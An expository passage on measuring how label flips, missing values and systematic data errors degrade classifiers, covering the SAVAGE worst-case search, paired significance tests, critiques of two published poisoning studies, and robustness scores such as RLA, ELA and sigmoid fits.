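Testers can try only a few error patterns by hand. Zhu and colleagues built a program called SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors) to search for the most harmful ones. This worst-case search covers errors that could arise in ordinary record-keeping, rather than changes that would escape a security check.

SAVAGE describes errors with a dependency graph, a diagram whose arrows show which columns affect errors in other columns. An arrow from "insurance status" to "wage", for example, could mean that wages are more often missing for patients who pay their own bills. A pattern then specifies which rows may contain errors and how likely those errors are. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, repayment records are missing with 95% probability for rejected applicants from a minority group, and complete for everyone else.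 The patterns can cover missing values, wrong labels or excluded rows. Users can limit the share of rows affected and rule out patterns they find implausible.

The search has two levels. The outer level selects the columns that define the rows at risk. It starts with single columns, keeps the few most harmful choices, extends each with one more column, and repeats this until the damage stops growing or the number of columns reaches a limit. For each choice of columns, the inner level tunes the settings, such as the range of ages affected and the probability of an error. It corrupts the training data, runs the whole cleaning and training process, scores the resulting model, and uses the scores so far to choose the next settings to try. SAVAGE needs only the final score from this process, so it works with any cleaning method or learning algorithm.

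Zhu and colleagues used seven datasets, ranging in size from 442 medical records to 3.2 million mortgage applications. They tested methods for cleaning data, making classifiers fairer, and attaching reliable margins of error to predictions. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

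The clearest comparison with random errors uses Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Zhu and colleagues introduced missing values, applied an automatic cleaning program called BoostClean, and trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a small neural network. They also tried two published poisoning attacks, Back Gradient and Gradient Cancelling. The table gives the AUC on clean test data for each percentage of corrupted training data.

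| | Logistic regression, 10% | 30% | 50% | Neural network, 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 random corruptions | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Back Gradient | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Gradient Cancelling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With 10% corruption, the pattern SAVAGE found cut the AUC of logistic regression to 0.58, while the worst of 100 random attempts left it at 0.85. Zhu and colleagues report that around 5% structured corruption severely harms performance, far more than random errors do. They give exact figures for this comparison only from 10% upwards, so the size of the gap at 5% is less certain.

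Several of the scores are below 0.5, so the models ranked people worse than guessing would. This could happen if the data lost the years of schooling only for well-educated high earners. The cleaning program fills the gaps with something close to the average. Nearly everyone still recorded as having a long education is then a low earner, and the model learns that long schooling goes with low pay. Random gaps weaken the link between schooling and income without reversing it.

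Wrong labels and excluded rows did more damage than missing values at the same rate. On the Adult dataset, corrupting 15% of the data with either error brought every cleaning method below an AUC of 0.6. With structured errors in 10% of the labels, the F1 score of an ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.555 to 0.32, and a fairness method designed to handle wrong labels reached only 0.20. After SAVAGE removed about a fifth of the values in one column, prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91.7% of the time with one method and 89% with another.

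SAVAGE also found more damaging patterns than experts had written by hand for an earlier benchmark, Shades-of-Null, which tested missing values in a diabetes dataset. The F1 score on clean data was 0.95. With 10% corruption, it was 0.88 for the benchmark's pattern and 0.81 for SAVAGE's. With 30%, the scores were 0.87 and 0.36. SAVAGE targeted people with diabetes who had no family history of it and had been pregnant at most twice. Zhu and colleagues think the scores differed mainly because the experts' patterns did not depend on the diagnosis.

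Some of the apparent damage in these figures may be due to chance, because SAVAGE picked the most harmful pattern by its score on the test set, and Zhu and colleagues then reported the score on that same set. This is a particular concern for the diabetes dataset, which has only 905 rows. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.85 to 0.58 on a dataset as large as Adult. It would be safer to search for the pattern with one set of held-out examples and report results on another.

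It is harder to judge how realistic the patterns are. Users of SAVAGE must make that judgement themselves, and the tool doesn't estimate how often a pattern occurs. Most of the patterns it can express also have fairly mild effects. In one test on employee records, Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings for all 5,619 possible dependency graphs. Even then, 4,885 lowered AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more.

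### What random corruption can show about the worst case

Repeating a random test many times is unlikely to find the worst case. Suppose a dataset has 45,000 rows, of which 1,000 belong to a vulnerable group. Corrupting 10% of all rows at random will affect about 100 of the group's rows, and almost always between 70 and 130. Even in a million draws, no single draw would in practice affect 900 of them. Random draws are much more like one another than like an error concentrated in the group, which probably explains why the worst of 100 draws did so little damage on Adult.

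Random corruption gives a minimum for the worst case. If randomly flipping 5% of the labels lowers accuracy by four points, the worst choice of 5% must lower it by at least four. A classifier that fails a random test is therefore fragile, and no elaborate search is needed to prove it. Passing shows only that the classifier tolerates errors spread evenly through the data. SAVAGE raises the minimum, but it doesn't find a maximum either, because it examines only some of the possible patterns and may miss a more harmful one.

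A search like SAVAGE's would show the bank how much damage a systematic fault could do, but not how likely that fault is. To judge how likely it is, the bank would have to examine the faults in its own records, for example by checking whether the missing incomes come mostly from one branch or one type of borrower.

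## Running the comparison and checking that a shift is real

In the spam example, the filter trained on unchanged data got 188 of 200 test messages right, and the one trained with ten wrong labels got 180. The wrong labels may have caused the whole drop, but luck could also have contributed. A different 200 test messages or a different ten labels would have given other scores, as would different starting weights if the filter had been a neural network. A tester can separate these causes only by planning the comparison beforehand and keeping each filter's prediction for every message.

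### Splitting the data and training both classifiers

The tester splits the data into a training set and a test set before changing anything, because corrupting the data first would put errors in the test set as well. The split should also be stratified, meaning that both sets keep the classes in the same proportions as the full data. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives an example of an unstratified split using the Iris data, which has 50 flowers of each of three species. One purely random split put 38, 28 and 34 of them in the training set and left 12, 22 and 16 for testing, so the rarest species in the training set was the most common in the test set. In a probe, this imbalance would be hard to separate from any shift in class balance that the corruption causes.

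Because the corruption comes before any cleaning, the tester works out the cleaning steps separately for each version of the training set. Filling the corrupted copy's missing incomes with an average from the uncorrupted one would train its classifier with information that would be unavailable in practice.

The tester then trains the clean and corrupted classifiers with the same random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Reusing the seed reproduces the same random choices. Raschka advises using a test set only once, because adjusting a classifier after seeing its test score makes later scores too optimistic. A response curve requires many scores from one test set, but this does little harm if nobody uses them to choose settings or decide which results to publish.

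### Repeating the run

A single run measures the drop in accuracy once, which doesn't show how much the drop varies. The tester therefore repeats the experiment with a new split of the data, a new random choice of labels to flip and a new training seed. Within each repeat, the clean and corrupted classifiers share the same split and training seed. Suppose they score 94% and 93% in one repeat, and 90% and 89% in another where the test cases happen to be harder. Each classifier's score differs by four points between repeats, but the drop is one point both times.

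Changing only the training seed is easier, but it misses most of the variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness contributed to the variation in scores on five tasks, including classifying images and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each. Resampling the data moved the scores most, and changing a network's starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance. They recommend varying as many sources as possible.

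The number of repeats a tester needs depends on what they are measuring. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work by Picard, who trained an image classifier with 50 seeds and found only half a percentage point between the best and worst accuracies. The paper itself measured how often a mathematical proof could guarantee that small changes to an input would not change its predicted class, and the gap across ten seeds was 83 percentage points. It also cites Jordan's finding that seeds which did well on one test set did no better than average on another, which suggests that the best seed's advantage is mostly luck.

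A statistical test can be useless if there are too few repeats. Such tests usually give a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) notes that with three pairs of runs, the widely used Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below 0.25, however large the effect. With five pairs the minimum is 0.0625, and with six it is about 0.03. Because of this limit, none of the 29 comparisons in *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data* (2026) was significant with five pairs. With 16 seeds, the paper found significant differences on all seven datasets.

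However, extra seeds don't provide extra data. When a tester repeatedly splits the same dataset, the training sets overlap, so the results are not independent. According to Raschka's summary of Dietterich's work, t-tests on such repeats often indicated differences that did not exist. Dietterich's alternative, which gave few false alarms, was to split the data in half five times, each time training on one half and testing on the other, then swapping them.

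### Whether to retune the settings

Most learning algorithms have settings that someone must choose, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. People usually try several values and keep the one that works best on examples set aside for testing them. After corrupting the data, the tester can keep the clean baseline's settings or choose new ones.

This choice can change the result. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) studied regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits how closely a classifier fits its training data. They attacked logistic regression and neural networks with carefully built poisoned examples, and chose the strength of the penalty using a small set of trusted data. The more of these examples they added, the stronger the chosen penalty became, which reduced the damage. Earlier studies had fixed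 the penalty in advance, which made the algorithms look more fragile than they are with a tuned penalty. These were worst-case attacks, so retuning may help less against random flips.

When retraining the classifier, the tester should retune its settings only if the owner normally does. If the bank retunes its classifier each time it retrains, a test with fixed settings exaggerates the harm. If it has used the same settings for years, a test that retunes them understates the harm. The tester should also treat the clean baseline and the corrupted classifier alike, because retuning only one would mix the effect of the tuning with the effect of the errors.

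If the bank has no trusted labels to tune with, a realistic test also corrupts the tuning examples, but never the test set. With two classes and symmetric flips, better settings still score better on average. By Angluin and Laird's formula, when 20% of labels are wrong, a classifier with a true error rate d has a measured error rate of 0.2 + 0.6d. The gaps between settings therefore shrink to 60% of their true size, so it takes more tuning examples to detect them. One-sided flips can favour the wrong settings. Retuning also adds randomness. Bouthillier and colleagues found that it caused about as much variation as changing the starting weights.

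### Comparing the predictions case by case

Even with perfect training data, a test score is only an estimate of how a classifier would do on an unlimited supply of similar cases. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test cases. For the spam filter's 94% on 200 messages, this is 1.7 percentage points. For an accuracy of 0.94 on 2,000 images it is about 0.005, so the true figure probably lies between 0.93 and 0.95. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this simple formula matched the variation they saw when they resampled the data in three classification tasks.

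When two classifiers are tested on the same cases, they tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the difference between their scores varies less than the standard errors of the separate scores suggest. McNemar's test, which Dietterich recommended for this comparison, uses only the cases that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong.

Suppose the corrupted spam filter lost eight messages that the clean one got right, and gained none. If the wrong labels had no effect, each message on which the filters differ would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The probability that eight tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the scores of 188 and 180 could also come from 12 losses and four gains. Sixteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 7.7% of the time, so this result would not count as significant.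 Both cases give the same two accuracies, so the paired counts are needed to distinguish them.

For larger numbers there is a shortcut. If b is the number of losses and c the number of gains, the tester calculates

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c),

and a result above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Raschka recommends the exact coin-toss calculation when the counts are below about 50.

All of this requires saving the individual predictions. *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of programs that detect network intrusions, keeps them all, so other researchers can recalculate its paired tests. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* could not run McNemar's test on one comparison because the earlier program had saved only the overall scores, even though both versions of the classifier were tested on the same images.

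A tester can also estimate in advance the smallest drop the experiment could detect. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), this depends on the size of the test set, how often the classifiers agree and how far apart their accuracies are. Suppose there are 2,000 test cases and the tester expects about 100 losses and gains in total. Chance alone typically makes the two counts differ by about ten, the square root of 100. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference would have to be about 28 cases, or 1.4 percentage points. With 20,000 test cases and the same rate of disagreement, a drop of about 0.4 points would be enough.

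McNemar's test compares two finished classifiers, so a significant result doesn't show that another random set of flips would have the same effect. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) deals with a similar problem by running the test separately for each of ten seeds and counting how many show a significant gain or loss. Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, they occur in about one of every 20 tests where nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction reduces them by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, but it also makes each test more likely to miss a real effect.

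### Checking each class

Large shifts can cancel out in the overall accuracy. Suppose the bank tests its classifiers on 800 repaid loans and 200 defaults. If the corrupted classifier gets 40 more repaid loans right but misses 40 more defaults, a fifth of the total, its accuracy stays the same. McNemar's test on all 1,000 loans then compares 40 gains with 40 losses and finds no difference.

The tester should report, for each true class, how many examples the classifier assigned to each class. Figures for a single class are less precise because they use fewer examples. With 200 test images per class, the standard error at 94% is 1.7 points for a single class, compared with half a point for the whole test set.

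### Random label flips on handwritten digits

Khan and Abusaqer followed much of this procedure. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, keeping the ten digits in proportion. They gave a random wrong label to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images (400, 800 or 1,600) and left the test set unchanged. At each rate, they trained a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest of 100 trees, with fixed settings and a single seed, 42. The table gives test accuracy and, in brackets, the change in the number of test images classified correctly.

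| | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.9005 | 0.8765 (−48) | 0.8590 (−83) | 0.8300 (−141) |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.8400 | 0.8125 (−55) | 0.8045 (−71) | 0.7905 (−99) |
| Random forest | 0.9475 | 0.9420 (−11) | 0.9440 (−7) | 0.9400 (−15) |

Khan and Abusaqer conclude that the forest was much more stable than the two linear classifiers. At 20%, the forest's score dropped by 15 images, compared with 99 and 141 for the linear classifiers, which is a wide enough gap to support the conclusion for the digits and settings they used. It is less clear that the forest lost any accuracy, because its drops of 0.0055, 0.0035 and 0.0075 are about the size of the standard error of a single score, 0.005, and may be due to chance.

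A paired test could settle the question for these particular forests, but it needs the numbers of losses and gains, which Khan and Abusaqer don't give. Two sets of counts that fit the published accuracies at the 20% rate lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Mostly the same errors | More varied errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both forests right | 1,870 | 1,840 |
| Only the clean forest right | 25 | 55 |
| Only the corrupted forest right | 10 | 40 |
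| Both wrong | 95 | 65 |
| p-value | 0.017 | 0.15 |

The drop of 15 images is significant only if the losses and gains together total about 50 images or fewer. For the drop of seven images at the 10% rate, the limit is nine. Each of these forests got more than 100 images wrong, so the real totals could easily exceed these limits.

The missing counts matter much less for the linear classifiers. The clean logistic regression got 199 images wrong, and the one trained with 5% wrong labels got 247 wrong. If they had no errors in common, there would be 247 losses and 199 gains, which gives the highest possible p-value, about 0.03. The same calculation gives 0.04 for the support vector machine at 5%, and lower values for both classifiers at the higher rates.

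The pattern of the forest's results also suggests that the drops are due to chance. It did worse with 5% of labels flipped than with 10%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, its accuracy fell by 0.0070, 0.0060 and 0.0020 as the corruption increased, so the drop was smallest when the most labels were flipped. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, but this is weaker evidence of a small real loss than six independent drops would be, because the three comparisons on each dataset share one baseline. If that baseline were high by chance, all three would look like losses.

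Accuracy and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the ten classes, can fall by similar amounts even when the damage is confined to a few classes. Khan and Abusaqer therefore can't infer from the fall in both that the damage was broad, and they give no results for individual digits that would show whether it was. For logistic regression at the 20% rate, they report that accuracy fell by 0.0705 and macro-F1 by 0.0716. A classifier that at first labels 180 of 200 images correctly in each of ten classes would show nearly the same falls if it made 141 more errors, all in three classes. Its accuracy would fall by 0.0705 and its macro-F1 by about 0.074, but it would recognise only two thirds of the images in those three classes.

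The classifiers' settings may also have affected the comparison. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine both separate classes with flat boundaries, yet the support vector machine scored six points lower on clean digits, probably because its settings suited the data badly. If so, tuning them might change how it responds to wrong labels.

### A larger study with impossible figures

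The group that flipped the most distant labels in Iris has also published a larger study with random flips. Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, trained classifiers to separate malicious from harmless activity in four network-security datasets. The smallest, BotDroid, has 1,367 records and the largest, CIC-IDS-2017, has 692,703. They flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels, in steps of five points, and compared six kinds of classifier:

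- support vector machines
- decision trees
- random forests
- naive Bayes
- nearest neighbours, which gives a new case the commonest label among the most similar training examples
- the perceptron, a very simple neural network

They conclude that decision trees are affected most, losing 14.42% of accuracy on average at the 25% rate, and that random forests are the most resistant. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset with 15% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by 15.04% for the tree and 8.5% for the forest. They describe support vector machines and naive Bayes as only slightly affected when the features are regular. They also identify 10% to 15% as the most effective rate for an attacker, because lower rates do little damage and 25% does enough that the owner would notice.

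Paracha and colleagues define an "adversarial success rate" as the proportion of poisoned examples that the model misclassifies. A proportion can't be negative, but 19 of the 120 values in their tables are. For example, the perceptron's rate on UNSW-NB15 is −0.40 with 10% of labels flipped. They may have calculated something else, such as the fall in accuracy, which is negative when accuracy rises.

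The rows for support vector machines and naive Bayes are also identical at all five rates on all four datasets. On BotDroid, for example, the values in both rows are 0.2, 0.29, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. The two algorithms learn so differently that 20 matching values are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Somebody probably copied a row, or the program saved one classifier's results under both names. The mistake may extend beyond these tables, because Paracha and colleagues also report the same loss of accuracy for both classifiers on CIC-IDS-2017, 35.14% between the 20% and 25% rates. A loss that large is also hard to reconcile with their description of both algorithms as only slightly affected.

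*A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reprints the tables with the same duplicate rows. The minus signs are missing but the digits are unchanged, so the perceptron's −0.40, the lowest value in the UNSW-NB15 table, becomes 0.40, the highest. The thesis also gives the test set as 25% of the data, while the article gives 20% for datasets that came without their own test set.

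Other conclusions go further than the experiment supports. Paracha and colleagues say that poisoning half the data leads to overfitting, but they stopped at 25%. They have little basis for calling 10% to 15% the best range for an attacker, because they did not test whether anyone would notice the damage at any poisoning level. They also say that flipped labels barely change the support vector machine's margin, the gap around its boundary. In their table for BotDroid, however, the margin shrinks by a factor of 17, from 0.008 to 0.00047, with 10% of labels flipped, then rises back to 0.006 at 15%. They report a "variance" for each model, but the formula subtracts the model's average accuracy from individual data samples, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with another random set of flips.

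The finding that a forest resists random flips better than a single tree is more believable. The figures for those two classifiers have no obvious faults, and the forest has the lower success rate at every corruption rate on every dataset. Khan and Abusaqer's forest was also stable. But the ranking of support vector machines and naive Bayes should not be relied on until somebody repeats the experiment.

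### A checklist for reading such a study

- Did the researchers split the data before corrupting it, and do they give the size of the test set?
- How many times did they redraw the corrupted examples, and how much did the results vary?
- Is each drop large compared with its sampling error, and do the researchers give the paired counts or the individual predictions?
- Did they keep the settings fixed or retune them, and did they treat the clean baseline the same way?
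- Do they report results for each class?
- Does the damage generally grow with the corruption rate? If not, is the irregularity larger than chance would explain?
- Is every number possible under its own definition, and do the text and tables agree?
- Do any two algorithms have exactly the same results?

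## Turning shifts in accuracy into a description of the model

When Khan and Abusager gave wrong labels to a fifth of their handwritten digits, the linear support vector machine lost less accuracy than logistic regression, but it was less accurate both before and after the change. Which model is more robust therefore depends on how the tester scores the loss of accuracy.

### Relative and equalized loss

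A common score is the Relative Loss of Accuracy (RLA), which divides the lost accuracy by the clean accuracy. If A₀ is the clean accuracy and Aₓ is the accuracy at corruption rate x, then

RLA = (A₀ − Aₓ)/A₀.

Logistic regression lost (0.9005 − 0.8300)/0.9005, or 7.8%, of its original accuracy. The support vector machine lost 5.9%.

Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, object that RLA favours classifiers that learned little. Their example is a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes. It is right half the time whatever happens to the training data, so its RLA is zero. A classifier that falls from 100% to 96% has an RLA of 0.04 and counts as less robust, even though it is still much more accurate. RLA also becomes negative when accuracy rises after the corruption, which Sáez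 and colleagues say is more common among classifiers that did badly before it.

An older measure, by Kharin and Zhuk, compares a classifier's errors with those of the best possible rule for the data. Outside simulations, people rarely know what that rule is. Sáez and colleagues therefore use a perfect classifier as the reference point, which gives the Equalized Loss of Accuracy (ELA):

ELA = (1 − Aₓ)/A₀.

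The top of the fraction is the error rate under corruption. Subtracting and adding A₀ there splits the score into two parts:

ELA = (1 − A₀ + A₀ − Aₓ)/A₀ = RLA + (1 − A₀)/A₀.

The second part depends only on clean accuracy, and is 0 for a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and 1 for the coin-flipper. The coin-flipper therefore now scores 1, and the classifier that fell to 96% scores 0.04. Lower scores are better, and scores can exceed 1.

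The table gives both scores for the digits with 20% of labels flipped, calculated from the accuracies that Khan and Abusager report.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 20% | RLA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.9005 | 0.8300 | 0.078 | 0.189 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.8400 | 0.7905 | 0.059 | 0.249 |
| Random forest | 0.9475 | 0.9400 | 0.008 | 0.063 |

The forest is best on both scores, while the support vector machine is second on RLA and logistic regression is second on ELA. Clean accuracy adds 0.190 to the support vector machine's ELA and 0.110 to logistic regression's, and this difference of 0.080 outweighs the 0.019 gap in RLA.

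The same reversal occurs with 10% of labels flipped, but not with 5%. It does not occur at any flip rate on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, where logistic regression does better on both scores. The reversal is also fairly fragile. With 20% of labels flipped, the two RLAs would have been equal if logistic regression had classified 106 fewer test images correctly, instead of 141 fewer. With 10% flipped, they would have been equal at 76 fewer instead of 83, and another random choice of flips could easily close that gap.

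### When the two scores disagree

Sáez and colleagues compared RLA and ELA on 32 public datasets, giving wrong labels to exactly 10% of the training examples. They used a support vector machine and C4.5, a decision-tree program that prunes branches likely to reflect noise. The two scores rank the classifiers differently on 13 of the datasets. On vowel, a speech dataset with 11 classes, the tree's accuracy fell from 78.59% to 74.91% and the support vector machine's from 99.33% to 87.11%. The tree had a much better RLA (0.047 against 0.123), but the support vector machine was still 12 points more accurate and had the better ELA. *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* (2017) also presents ELA as a correction to RLA, because RLA takes so little account of the starting accuracy.

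However, ELA may not add much to the accuracies themselves. On all 32 datasets, the classifier with the better ELA is also the one with the higher accuracy after corruption. When the two rankings differ, ELA can be misleading. Suppose one classifier falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and another from 0.82 to 0.81. The first has the better (lower) ELA, 0.211 against 0.232, even though it lost more accuracy and is now less accurate. It has the better ELA because it was more accurate on clean labels, which the owner may not have.

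A tester who wants to choose a classifier for data with a known error rate should therefore compare accuracies at that rate. The plain drop, A₀ − Aₓ, instead measures how much accuracy the owner could gain by correcting the labels. Reports should include A₀ and Aₓ, since readers can calculate either score from them but can't recover them from RLA alone.

### The sigmoid rule

RLA and ELA each describe one corruption rate. Mirylenka, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise*, try to describe the whole response curve with a few numbers. They replace the corruption rate with

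Z = ln((1 + S)/(1 + N)),

where S is the number of correct training labels, N is the number of wrong ones and ln is the natural logarithm. The added ones keep Z defined when either number is zero. Z is positive when most labels are right, zero when half are, and negative when most are wrong.

They then fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the accuracies:

accuracy = m + (M − m)/(1 + b·e^(−c(Z − d))).

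The idea behind this "sigmoid rule" is that an algorithm learns almost nothing useful while nearly all the labels are wrong. Its accuracy climbs once there are enough correct labels, then levels off when it has learned as much as it can. The fitted curve gives several descriptions of the classifier:

- The minimum, m, and the maximum, M, are the accuracies at the two flat ends. The distance between them is the most that label errors can cost.
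- The slope, c, shows how sharply accuracy changes in the middle of the curve.
- The active range is the stretch of Z over which accuracy covers the middle 90% of the distance from m to M. Outside it, correcting more labels makes little difference.
- The midpoint, at Z = d + (ln b)/c, is where accuracy is halfway between m and M.

Some of these overlap. By the formula, the active range is always about 5.9/c wide, so a steep slope and a narrow active range are the same property. The parameters b and d both only move the curve sideways, so many pairs of values produce the same curve. The four separate unknowns are therefore m, M, c and the midpoint.

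The best curve depends on the user. Mirylenka and colleagues describe two robots that share sensor readings over a faulty connection. The robots' designer might choose the classifier with the highest minimum accuracy, to avoid very poor decisions when many labels are wrong. Someone about to pay for label checking might prefer a steep curve, because each correction raises accuracy more.

Mirylenka and colleagues fitted curves for 24 datasets, 14 real and ten artificial, with 2 to 26 classes. They used five classifiers: naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a decision tree with naive Bayes classifiers at its end points, and a program that learns if-then rules. They trained each classifier on half of each dataset at 20 levels of wrong labels, from 0% to 95%, and tested it on the other half with the labels unchanged. They averaged the results over ten random splits. They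 also tested three kinds of classifier for ordered data, such as a robot's successive sensor readings, on 18 more datasets.

The sigmoid fitted closely in the examples shown, with correlations above 0.99 on one robot dataset. On average, the support vector machine improved fastest as the labels got better. Nearest neighbours had a smaller gap between minimum and maximum, so label quality affected it less. Datasets with more classes tended to have curves with shallower slopes (a rank correlation of −0.34), and those with more examples tended to have steeper ones (0.18, or 0.48 for ordered data). Mirylenka and colleagues conclude that a dataset's basic characteristics can help in choosing an algorithm before running a noise test.

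The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlations are modest. Those for the first group of datasets come from treating the results of five algorithms on 24 datasets as 120 separate observations, which makes them look more certain than they are. The predictions were also poor. A linear model had a typical error of 0.35 when predicting the maximum accuracy on a dataset it had not seen. The fitting program only allowed maximums between 0.5 and 1, so guessing 0.75 every time would never have been wrong by more than 0.25. A logistic model reduced the error to 0.19. Mirylenka and colleagues say the results are not precise enough to predict how a specific algorithm will perform.

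Part of a curve's shape also comes from the noise rather than the algorithm. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) shows that with n equally common classes and uniformly random errors, the labels carry no information when a fraction (n − 1)/n of them is wrong. With two classes, this is the 50% limit in Angluin and Laird's model, where Z is zero. Beyond that limit, most labels are wrong, and a two-class algorithm that learns them well gives the opposite of the right answer. With ten classes, the labels carry no information at 90% wrong, where Z is about −2.2. More classes therefore move the bottom of the curve further from the clean end, which may explain some of the shallower slopes.

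### Why four points cannot fix the curve

Khan and Abusager's study used 8,000 training images, which gives the following values of Z.

| Wrong labels | None | 400 (5%) | 800 (10%) | 1,600 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 8.99 | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

The clean point is far from the others, with no points in between. Its position also depends on the size of the dataset. With 80,000 clean images it would move to 11.3, while the 5% point would stay at 2.94. The bigger problem is that all four points are near the top of the curve. With ten classes, the bottom is near −2.2, and reaching it would take 7,200 wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), neural networks trained on the same kind of digits lost accuracy only slowly until they approached that limit.

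Very different curves can therefore fit the same four results. The next table shows three such curves for logistic regression, all with a maximum of 0.9005. Each passes within 0.001 of every measured accuracy, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.007.

| Assumed minimum | Slope | Labels wrong at the midpoint | Predicted accuracy, 50% wrong | Predicted accuracy, 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
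| 0.10 | 0.73 | 86% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 64% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 22% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The measurements don't favour any of these three, and all three must be wrong at 90%, where the labels carry no information and accuracy should be about 0.10. The choice of formula is an assumption too. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026), which studies errors in the inputs rather than the labels, uses the Gompertz function, an asymmetric S-shaped curve.

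A few more points may not help if they all come from one part of the curve. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied Laya, a language-model classifier that reads a message and a question and gives a probability for each possible answer. They measured its accuracy with seven amounts of training data and fitted a three-parameter curve. The curve levelled off at 99.9%, with an uncertainty range of 97.8% to 100%. But a second AI model disagreed with 3.5% of the test answers, which suggests a ceiling nearer 97%. When Khan and Misri forced the curve to level off at 94%, 96% or 98%, it fitted the seven points almost as well.

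Mirylenka and colleagues could estimate the minimum and midpoint because their 20 noise levels covered nearly the whole range. A tester with four points near the top can still describe the part of the curve they measured. Logistic regression lost accuracy at a rate of 4.8 points per 10% of labels flipped over the first 5%, then 3.5 over the next 5%, and 2.9 between 10% and 20%. The first of these figures is the relevant one for a bank with 3% of its labels wrong. (A different slope, which measures how quickly a model learns a backdoor, belongs to the section on single examples and planted patterns.)

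### What accuracy leaves out

Many classifiers give a probability as well as a class. A classifier is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right, so that when it gives a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Label errors can make the calibration worse without reducing the accuracy. As *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) shows for two classes, symmetric flips change each example's class probability in the same way as they changed the bank's recorded default rates. With 20% of labels flipped, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.56. Both are still above one half, so a classifier that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would choose the same classes as before, but with less confidence. This doesn't affect a spam filter that picks the likelier class, but it matters to the bank, because the same kind of shift pushed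 acceptable applicants over the 15% cutoff.

Khan and Misri observed something similar when they retrained Laya with wrong labels and tested it on 1,065 clean items. Their table includes the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar stated confidence. "Confusable" errors replace the right answer with the wrong option that clean models favour most.

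| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy (points) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

When 10% of the training labels were randomly wrong, accuracy hardly moved and the calibration error fell slightly, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident, a shift of 11 points. The calibration error measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so testers should report the signed difference as well. Each kind of error was tested in only one run. The training program also adjusted the model's confidence using examples with the same share of wrong labels, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from learning and how much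 from that adjustment.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many individual decisions changed. In the 10% run, 3.7% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another, 8.1% of the answers changed. This is less than the 9.5% of items on which two models trained on clean labels with different random seeds disagreed. With 20% confusable errors, 13.9% of the answers changed, mostly for the worse.

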